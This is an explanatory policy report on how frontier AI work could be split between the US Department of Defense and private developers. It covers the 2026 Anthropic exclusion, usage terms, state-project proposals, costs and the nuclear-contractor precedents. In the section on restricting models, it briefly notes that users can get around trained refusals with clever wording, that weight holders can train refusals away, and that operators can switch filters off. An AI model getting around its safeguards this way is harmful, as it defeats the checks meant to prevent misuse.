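# Dividing AI development between defence departments and private contractors

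## Who builds frontier AI and how a defence department buys it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. In the United States, private companies build these models, mainly for businesses and private users. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The US Department of Defense buys access to such models instead of building its own. It signed its first large agreements with all four companies in July 2025, and in early 2026 it broke with Anthropic over who decides what the military may do with a model.

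Governments have long shared defence work with private suppliers, and the break raised the question of how to do so for AI. If some capabilities prove too dangerous or too important for an ordinary market, the state might take charge of those and have companies work on them as contractors, private firms that do work or supply products for the government under an agreement. Someone would still have to pay for the models, own them, keep them safe, steer their development and decide on their use, but these responsibilities could be divided among different parties.

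The US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### What a company sells, and how it limits it

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Training takes months and a very large number of specialised chips, but the resulting files fit on a few storage drives. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without its maker's help. Most leading companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's and sell access, so customers can send requests and get answers but never receive the files. Other companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Martin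 (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, describes one Pentagon supplier, the start-up Reflection, as a maker of open-source AI.

A company can restrict what customers do with its model in several ways. One is to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so every copy has it. But users can sometimes get around it with clever wording, the model sometimes refuses harmless questions, and anyone who has the weights can train the tendency away. Military analysts have ordinary reasons to ask about explosives or targets, so a model that refuses as readily as a consumer product can be a nuisance to the armed forces. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal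 refusal rates", a detail revealed through a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the Intercept, a news site.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the main model's requests and answers and block some of them. They run on the same servers as the model, so whoever operates the servers can tighten, loosen or switch off the filters without changing the model's weights.

The last method is a usage restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July 2026 company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a restriction has no technical force, so it depends on the customer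 complying or on the company detecting a breach and acting on it, which is hard when the work is secret. The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. The Oxford policy scholar Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, traces that preference to a January 2026 strategy memorandum that required officials to put such a clause into all contracts within 180 days.

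These methods are independent, so changing one leaves the others in place. For example, a model can still decline a use that the contract allows, and a very compliant model can come with a strict contract.

### The officials who buy

Civilians run the Pentagon. The President appoints the Secretary of Defense with the Senate's consent, and the Secretary directs the department and the armed forces under the President. Congress funds the department and can attach conditions to the money by law. The department makes little of what it uses. Its officials decide what they need, choose a supplier, sign a contract and test what arrives.

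Three offices matter most for AI. Pete Hegseth, as Secretary, sets policy and decided to exclude Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is the department's chief technology officer and has spoken for it publicly in that dispute. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works under him, puts AI into use across the department. It made the July 2025 agreements and described its method at the time as "commercial-first", meaning that it takes what the market already offers and adapts it to military work (CDAO, 2025).

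A Pentagon memo of December 2021 set up the CDAO to replace an earlier AI centre and report directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary. This put the department's research into new technology and its main office for buying AI under one official. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" and quotes the first head of the earlier centre, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who read it as a message that AI was not a priority. Supporters said the move would bring research and deployment closer together, and the CDAO said it would speed up adoption.

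In November 2026 the office changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programmes and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who came from Amazon's cloud business in January, is still its head, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Documents on the agreements of 2025 and early 2026 use the older name.

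### Classified networks and impact levels

Much of the department's office work runs on unclassified systems, including GenAI.mil, a portal that staff have used since December 2025 to access commercial AI models. Secret work runs on classified networks, which are government networks approved for secret information and not connected to the public internet. Users there cannot reach a model on a company's public servers, so someone has to install the model inside the network first.

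The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an impact level according to the sensitivity of the data it may carry. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* lists four: level 2 for public or non-critical information, levels 4 and 5 for increasingly sensitive material that is still mostly unclassified, and level 6 for classified information up to secret. The War Department's release on its May 2026 agreements also names a level 7. Martin says levels 6 and 7 both stop at secret, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The second reading fits the official documents better, since level 6 already covers secret information and the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks,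 leaves anything above secret to other rules.

The same guide counts a cloud system as "on-premises" if it is on a military base or in a commercial building under the direct control of defence personnel and defence security rules. A data centre's address therefore does not reliably show who controls the copy of a model inside it.

### Five powers over a model

Government control of AI can be split into five powers, though people often speak of it as one. Paying means financing the model. Owning means having legal title to it, with the right to sell or license it. Holding means having the weights on machines that one controls. Directing means deciding what the developers build next and what they train the model to do or decline. Deciding use means choosing which tasks the finished model performs.

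Different parties can hold these powers, and in ordinary defence procurement they usually do. The F-35 fighter, built by the American company Lockheed Martin, is a familiar example.

| Power | F-35 fighter | Commercial frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Congress through the Pentagon's budget, with shares from allied governments | Investors and commercial customers; the Pentagon pays for access and adaptation |
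| Owning | The armed services own their aircraft; the maker keeps rights in much of the design | The company |
| Holding | The services have the aircraft; the maker has much of the technical data | The company and its cloud partners, except where a copy runs inside a government system |
| Directing | A Pentagon programme office sets requirements; the maker does the engineering | The company, which may take requests from the Pentagon |
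| Deciding use | The President, the Secretary and military commanders | In dispute |

The fighter shows that paying for a system does not give a defence department every power over it. The Pentagon financed the aircraft and owns the ones it flies, but it depends on Lockheed Martin for repairs and upgrades because the company kept so much of the technical data. Lockheed Martin, in turn, has no say in where a squadron flies or what it attacks.

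With frontier models, the company has most of the powers, and the parties disagree about the last one. They also describe the disagreement differently. In Rosen's account, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Michael describes much wider restrictions. In a November 2026 television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He added that a supplier with such terms is of no use to a department whose other suppliers develop weapons.

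### Why AI does not fit the usual pattern

Companies build fighters because governments order them, but frontier models exist because private investors expected to sell them to other customers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. Its 2025 Pentagon award had a ceiling of $200 million, and all four awards made in the same month, at their ceilings, come to about one per cent of what the share sale raised. Lockheed Martin has little room to refuse terms because it can sell a fighter only to its own government and to foreign buyers that the government approves, whereas an AI company can lose the Pentagon as a customer and stay in business.

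That freedom has limits, because the government can do more than stop buying. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' government work. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, Anthropic lost far more than the Pentagon contract.

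Civilians and soldiers also use much the same product. In August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A company can tune a separate version for military customers, but it starts from a model it built for the general market, which already refuses some requests. The overlap also causes trouble in the other direction, because an ability that a government would like to keep to itself may appear first in a commercial product. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, is good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software, and the same skill can be used to find weaknesses to attack.

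AI also develops much faster than a weapon like the F-35. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop that aircraft in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI companies release new models every few months, so a security review that takes months can use up much of the time a model is among the best. Policy can become outdated just as quickly. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its exclusion on 4 March 2026. Breaking Defense wrote that by 1 May the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, and Michael was calling that model "a separate national security moment".

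### The main events, July 2025 to December 2026

The government excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each exclusion in a different court. One side won in August and the other in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the outcomes could differ.

- 14 July 2025: the CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each.
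- February 2026: Anthropic rejects Hegseth's demand that it drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the two sides break.
- 1 May 2026: the Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them, to put AI on its classified networks.
- 27 August 2026: a federal judge in California strikes down one designation but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out.
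- 25 September 2026: the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
- December 2026: that designation is still in force on the latest reports; Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree.

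## Five ways to divide the work between the state and private firms

The Pentagon now buys access to commercial models, which puts it near one end of a range. At the other end, the government would build frontier models itself and bar private companies from doing so. Most proposals fit one of five arrangements, which differ in the powers they give the state.

### From buying a service to running a project

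The simplest arrangement is to buy a commercial service. The company improves the model at its own expense, and the department gets new versions soon after other customers do. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, works largely this way. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that up to two million people a week used the portal. He said perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before it opened. However, the department gets a product designed for the wider market, and the supplier can refuse to allow certain uses or withdraw the product.

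The department can also pay a firm to adapt a model the firm has already built. The firm trains a copy on military material or makes it less likely to refuse requests, then installs it on classified systems. Adapting a model costs far less than building one. But the firm still decides how the underlying model develops, and it has to repeat the adaptation with each new release or the military version falls behind.

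The state takes a larger role in a separate classified programme staffed by contractors. Officials run the programme and set its goals, the state owns what it produces, and private firms supply engineers with security clearances. It could concentrate on one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, while the same firms kept selling general models to everyone else. It could build on model weights licensed from a company or train a model from scratch, which costs much more.

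In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site, the machines and the results, while a company or university employs the staff and manages the research under a long contract. The American nuclear weapons laboratories work like this. The contractor has more freedom than in a classified programme, because officials set the mission and leave most technical decisions to the laboratory's managers.

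Unlike these arrangements, a single state project is exclusive. The government brings frontier development into one programme and absorbs private efforts or shuts them down. Companies might still supply chips, data centres and people, but they could no longer train frontier models independently.

| Arrangement | Paying | Owning | Holding | Directing | Deciding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Investors and customers; the Pentagon pays for access | Company | Company or its cloud partner | Company | Pentagon, within terms the company accepts |
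| Defence version | Investors pay for the base model; the Pentagon pays for the adaptation | Company, with some rights for the Pentagon if the contract grants them | Company, plus a copy inside a government system | Company for the base model; Pentagon for the adaptation | Pentagon, within the contract |
| Classified programme staffed by contractors | Pentagon | State, except for any base model under licence | State | Officials | State |
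| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | State | State | State owns the machines; contractor staff run them | Officials set the mission; the contractor manages the research | State |
| Single state project | State, perhaps with allies | State, or a joint body it controls | State | State | State |

The rows are ordered by how much control the government has over a particular model, not over the frontier. A government could fully own a laboratory whose models were two years behind those sold commercially. Only the single project changes what private companies may build. The other four arrangements can operate at the same time, so the Pentagon could buy ChatGPT for office work and keep a classified programme for cyber operations.

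### Plans and forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a single project in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI more capable than people, mainly because he thought no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies or be trusted to command it alone. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but thought outright nationalization unnecessary. People often summarise his forecast as the state taking over the companies, but he expected something nearer to defence contracting, in which AI companies and cloud providers would enter a joint venture with the government and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Under this arrangement, the state would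 direct the work and decide how the AI was used, while private firms kept a large role.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a similar story as fiction. The leading American company, OpenBrain, stays private while the government gradually takes more control. After Chinese spies steal the weights of one model, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Officials consider taking over the company but decide against it because they fear slowing it down. In one of the two endings, the President uses emergency powers to make rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The story shows how a company could stay legally in private hands while control over its security, computing power and plans passed to the state, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

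*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the fullest design for a shared project. It proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 programme, with one lead contractor, subcontractors in several countries and allies who pay a share of the cost. Governments would provide money, land, permits, energy and security, while the companies would provide chips, data centres and the skill to train models.

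Under Belfield's plan, the partnership would grow in stages. Its members would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because the current one would already be sold out. They would build a computing cluster, train one frontier model on it and expand if that went well. They would wait until then to bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or to nobody else. The partnership could eventually become the only project. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, with allies and companies consulted and free to leave. He offers two options for access to the finished model. The partnership could run it centrally and answer requests from member countries, or it could send the weights to licensed bodies in each country under inspection, as enrichment plants send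 fuel to nuclear power stations.

Belfield compares this allied project with a private project and a purely American state project on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five of them: legitimacy, safety, low risk of misuse, avoiding arms races and avoiding war. The American project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility, where the allied project comes last. The American project, which people discuss most, ranks last on arms races, war and misuse. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as an opening to a debate.

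Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the government has centralised the work, without taking a side on whether it should, and draws on interviews with specialists to ask what would keep the project from going wrong. Her main safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what the systems may do. She also proposes internal auditors, rules for pausing, and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks. Technical staff would report every quarter, whenever computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Another division would follow foreign projects and prepare for crises, and a research group would work on ways to verify international agreements. The board would also limit how much of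 the project's research AI systems could carry out.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel for urgent warnings about dangerous AI abilities. One of her precedents is CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a procedure that obliges the project to resolve a staff member's objection instead of just filing it. Many of these features restrain the government itself. Today a supplier can refuse and a customer can go elsewhere, but a single project would remove both checks, so its designers would have to build replacements.

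### Control without taking ownership

The government does not have to choose one arrangement and announce it. Under soft nationalization, state control over AI companies grows through many separate measures, and nobody takes ownership. The argument for expecting this path is practical. Google, Microsoft and Meta have woven their AI work into much larger businesses, a takeover would provoke lawsuits and political resistance, and officials can probably meet most security concerns with milder tools. The possible measures run from light to heavy for each of the five powers:

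| Power | Lighter measures | Heavier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | One-off contracts for particular tools | Development partnerships; limits on private profit |
| Owning | A minority shareholding of 10 to 25 per cent | A majority stake or full purchase; state title to inventions |
| Holding | Security standards, outside audits, staff clearances | State ownership of the main computing clusters |
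| Directing | Reports on large training runs; resident government inspectors | Approval of each run; government seats on the board; choice of executives |
| Deciding use | Reports on customers and misuse | Licences for particular uses; a government agency as the only distributor |

The term is too broad. Inspections and ordinary contracts appear on the same scale as a full purchase, although governments inspect and buy from many industries that nobody would call nationalized. The term fits the heavier measures better than the lighter ones.

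The United States used several of these tools in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release (Fortune, 2026). The same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and at the end of June officials lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The government owned no share in either company, but for a time it influenced who could use their best products.

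In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he also ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier. Export controls restrict foreign sales, which matter to these companies, so they give officials a way to apply pressure in disputes that have little to do with exports.

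### The debate on ownership stakes

A separate argument concerns who should profit from AI. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own shares, which would go into a public fund (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). The government would also get voting rights and board seats, and citizens would receive payments from the fund's returns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, so a few owners should not keep all the proceeds.

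OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting a milder version. He suggested that each leading American AI company put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Ziady wrote that the talks were at an early stage in early July and that a deal might need an act of Congress. Trump liked the general idea, but his remark that he was speaking to the major companies about it surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was reportedly not discussing a transfer of shares.

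The administration had already made similar deals in other industries. It took nearly 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and the Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, becoming its largest shareholder with an effective 15 per cent. The government's "golden share" in US Steel gives it a veto over decisions such as plant closures but is not ordinary equity, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

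These cases show that shareholding and control do not always go together. Thubron points out that the Intel stake came without a board seat. The government also obtained its veto over US Steel without taking an ordinary stake. A 5 per cent holding in OpenAI would earn money for the public if the company did well, but it would not give the Pentagon the model weights or any say over whether a model refuses a military request. Sanders's half-share with board seats could give the government influence over development, but the company would still own its models, and military use would still depend on a contract.

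Critics object mainly that the government would profit as a shareholder from the growth of an AI company it might have to restrain as a regulator. The Decoder adds that a government with money in a failing company has a reason to bail it out. Cato Institute (2026) warns that Trump's stakes set a precedent that Sanders now wants to use for other ends. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill and warned against government stakes in general, according to Ma (2026). In *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*, published in Bloomberg, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg complained that both parties saw quick money and neither was thinking about the longer term.

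A few writers want full public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors desert them. Their product development would work like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, separate from the business of running data centres. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for seizure with almost no compensation, partly because he sees the companies embedding themselves in the security agencies. The Pentagon has the opposite complaint, that a supplier refuses to cooperate.

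The Pentagon's leadership has rejected state ownership. When a television interviewer asked Michael on 16 September 2026 whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he answered "I hope not", according to BOL News. He argued that these were already among the largest businesses in the world and that the government should not "get in the middle". He would rather enforce existing laws against faulty products than regulate development in advance. His threat of export controls a month later is consistent enough with this position, because he wants the companies to stay private and fund themselves but also wants the means to make them cooperate.

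### The case for state control

Security is the strongest argument for giving the state more of the work. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government, rates the protection of model weights from one to five. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and levels four and five are meant to stop attacks by states. According to Belfield, no company reached level three in 2024. Companies probably cannot reach level five without help from intelligence agencies. They also have little reason to try alone. The measures include intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, and a firm that imposed them while its competitors did not would lose staff and time.

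But this argument supports state protection more than state ownership. The government could guard weights that a company owns, or require every frontier developer to meet the same security standard. State secrecy has also failed before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union despite its tight security. If all frontier work moved to one site, the defenders would have less to guard, but a single successful spy could take everything.

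A second argument for a single project is that it could reduce racing. Companies that compete for customers and investors have reason to release models before testing them fully, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could wait. Without that lead, the race would continue between countries, and an openly national project may give rivals more reason to hurry. The outcome also depends on who runs the project. Stanley, speaking in September 2026, called a slowdown in AI "unilateral disarmament" and said the United States had to maintain its dominance. An institution with that view might end the race between American companies but still race other countries at full speed. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this danger and wants the project to keep the option of abandoning its goal if the evidence shows that it cannot proceed safely.

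The third argument is that an elected government has a better claim than company executives to decide on weapons and surveillance. A handful of executives now make decisions that could affect everyone, and no voter chose them. Michael, who opposes ownership, also warned against leaving them too much power. Congress can hold hearings and cut off money, but a secret programme can escape most of this oversight. The government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even from the Vice President. Moving a decision from a company to a government makes it more public only if somebody outside the programme can find out about it and object.

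### Staff, revenue and concentrated power

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent some years at a frontier company, says a state takeover could go wrong because much of what such a company knows exists only in its employees' heads. Training a frontier model involves many judgements that nobody has written down, and sometimes a run succeeds for reasons the staff cannot explain. Officials can seize chips and files, but they cannot make researchers stay or work hard. The researchers who matter most often have enough money to leave, and many joined for the mission. Meta's experience gives some support to this. It offered individual researchers tens of millions of dollars but still had not rejoined the leading group when jhallard was writing in early 2026.

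The essay follows an invented dispute. The government first obtains an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then demands the newest one, finds that the model's refusals are built into its weights, and forces the company to train them away. The company complies slowly. Three or four senior people resign, and reorganising their teams delays unrelated work. Investors price in political risk, so the company has trouble paying for the computing power it has already ordered. The government bails it out in return for board seats. Security clearances divide the staff, and customers gradually leave. At the end the state controls a company that has fallen behind the frontier.

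This sequence is plausible, but each step makes the next more likely only if nothing intervenes. Anthropic's experience is evidence against the financial part, because its share sale in November 2026 succeeded even though the Pentagon had excluded the company eight months earlier. However, exclusion is milder than a takeover, which remains untested. Anthropic had also kept to its limits, so its researchers had less reason to leave than those in the story.

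The same essay points out that AI companies are trying to automate their research, which is a reason to doubt its conclusion. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but it would resemble an ordinary defence contractor if it came to rely on 15 executives and a lot of software instead. If automation goes well, a government that waits a few years may find a takeover much easier.

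Revenue from customers funds the next model, and their use of the current one shows developers where it fails. A secret programme has few users and sells nothing, so it loses that income and much of that information. The loss varies widely across the five arrangements. The commercial service and the defence version leave the business intact. A classified programme can avoid most of the loss by licensing a company's newest base model, but it then depends on that company for the underlying research. A single project that ended commercial sales would bear the whole loss. Belfield notes that such a project would also hurt the stock market, since technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500.

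In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues mainly that government control would concentrate power. AI systems produce and sort information, so officials with influence over an AI company could influence what people read and say. Thierer points to US Steel, where the administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If officials use such power over a steel mill, he reasons, they will use it over a chatbot's answers. He also expects companies to focus on pleasing officials instead of customers, and cites the old American airline regulator, which protected established airlines so heavily that its own chairman helped to abolish it. He prefers to address harms from AI through taxes and laws that apply to everyone.

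Thierer counts even minority shareholdings as "soft" nationalization, a broader definition than the one above. He treats all forms of state control as versions of one mistake, which makes his argument less useful for a defence department's choices. His evidence comes mostly from rules and ownership that covered whole civilian markets, so it counts strongly against a single state project and Sanders's half-share. It has little bearing on a classified programme that works on cyber weapons while the commercial market continues. State programmes have also produced technology that markets later adopted. Belfield's examples are the internet and satellite navigation, both of which began in American defence.

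### What a takeover would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the budget year that overlaps most with those plans, approved about $901 billion for national defence.

| Item | Amount | Share of the $901 billion defence total |
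|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's four AI awards of July 2025, at their ceilings | $0.8 billion | 0.09% |
| Five per cent of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | 5% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending of the four companies | $725 billion | 80% |
| All of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | 95% |

To replace this private investment, the American government would have to spend an extra four-fifths of its defence budget every year. Even if Congress approved the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Trump called for in fiscal 2027, the companies' planned investment would equal almost half of it.

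The comparison overstates what a state project would need. Most of the four companies' data centres serve ordinary customers, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. A government that wanted frontier models for its own purposes would need almost none of this. In 2024 Belfield estimated that one frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up. He put the cost of the whole cluster at about ten times as much. Based on past trends, he expected the cost of a run to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. He calculated that by 2030 the largest possible run would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

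Belfield compares those sums with the F-35, for which he gives an initial research and development cost of $400 billion. That figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying the entire American fleet, which is spread over several decades. An AI cluster would have to be paid for within a few years and then replaced. The United States could afford a state project on this scale as it could afford a war, but Congress would have to treat AI as an emergency, and Belfield himself doubts that it will.

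A smaller classified programme, costing 5 per cent of the four companies' planned spending, would need about $36 billion a year, or 4 per cent of the defence total. That is more than the Pentagon spends annually on any single weapons programme, including the F-35. But it could still afford to build and keep certain dangerous capabilities if private investors kept paying for the general models on which they are built.

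### France and China

France has put more expertise inside the state without trying to replace its AI industry. In 2024 the ministry of the armed forces set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with its own engineers and a classified supercomputer near Paris. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French developer of general-purpose models. It gives the armed services and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. AMIAD oversees the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure under French control.

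In terms of the five powers, this is a defence version with an unusually capable customer. Private investors pay for most of Mistral's development, and the company owns and directs its models. The state holds copies and decides what its forces do with them. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so giving the ministry a copy departs less from its normal business than it would for OpenAI or Anthropic. France also wants independence from American suppliers, so it can accept somewhat weaker models from a domestic company. The Pentagon does not face that trade-off, because several of the world's strongest developers are American.

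China's armed forces buy a good deal of AI through tenders, although the state is often described as simply commanding the country's technology companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms outside the traditional defence sector that reported no state ownership, and most of those firms had started after 2010. The large state-owned defence groups were still among the leading suppliers. Published awards leave out the most secret work, and many of these contracts are for drones, sensors or data analysis and don't involve a frontier model. The study therefore shows that the military buys widely from civilian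 firms, but it cannot show who controls China's best models.

The biggest difference from the American case is the supplier's position in a dispute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has many informal ways to punish a company that resists. Even a Chinese developer that owns its model, holds the weights and pays for the research has little chance of doing what Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms and sued the government.

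## How the United States divided nuclear weapons work with contractors

Since 1942 the US government has paid for and owned nearly all of its nuclear weapons programme, while companies and universities have done most of the work. These contractors could refuse work, unlike a Chinese AI developer today. DuPont, the University of California and AT&T each gave up a job that officials considered vital to national defence, and the government replaced each of them.

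### DuPont's one-dollar contract

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, needed a company to produce plutonium on an industrial scale. Chemists had first made the metal less than two years earlier, in amounts too small to see. Groves wanted DuPont, a chemical and explosives company that designed and built its own factories. DuPont hesitated because nuclear reactors were far outside its experience and it was short of engineers. Its experts studied the research for a week and thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely even on favourable assumptions. Groves told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. According to the Nuclear Museum, Crawford Greenewalt, later DuPont's president, recalled that it then "became a question of patriotic duty".

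The government agreed to reimburse DuPont's costs, pay it a fixed fee of one dollar and cover any losses or liabilities, and it would own every patent from the work, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *DuPont Company*. The government also owned the plant, at Hanford in Washington State, and had acquired the land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the plant's cost at $350 million and reported that DuPont waited years for its dollar.

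DuPont had refused a profit because critics had called it one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its managers feared hearing the charge again. This left it with no earnings from the project to offset the losses from a disaster, and nobody knew what an untested reactor might do to the surrounding country. The indemnity made the tiny fee acceptable. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the project, which Groves welcomed because it spared him from coordinating company engineers and university scientists. The Chicago laboratory that had done the research took a subordinate role, which caused friction at first.

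The federal government therefore paid for the plant, owned it and decided what to do with the plutonium, while DuPont directed the engineering and ran the site. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a successor. It left Hanford a year later despite a plea from the Secretary of War, and General Electric took over a working plant. In 1950 the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, for the hydrogen bomb programme. DuPont agreed to return for another one-dollar fee, provided that it had full responsibility and that President Truman confirmed the project's importance in writing. The company stayed at Savannah River until 1989.

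### Civilian ownership and automatic secrecy

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the programme. An early proposal, the May-Johnson Bill, provided for military oversight, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Nobody could build an atomic weapon without its permission. It could hire contractors to run its plants, but they had to report to it, admit its inspectors and ask before subcontracting work.

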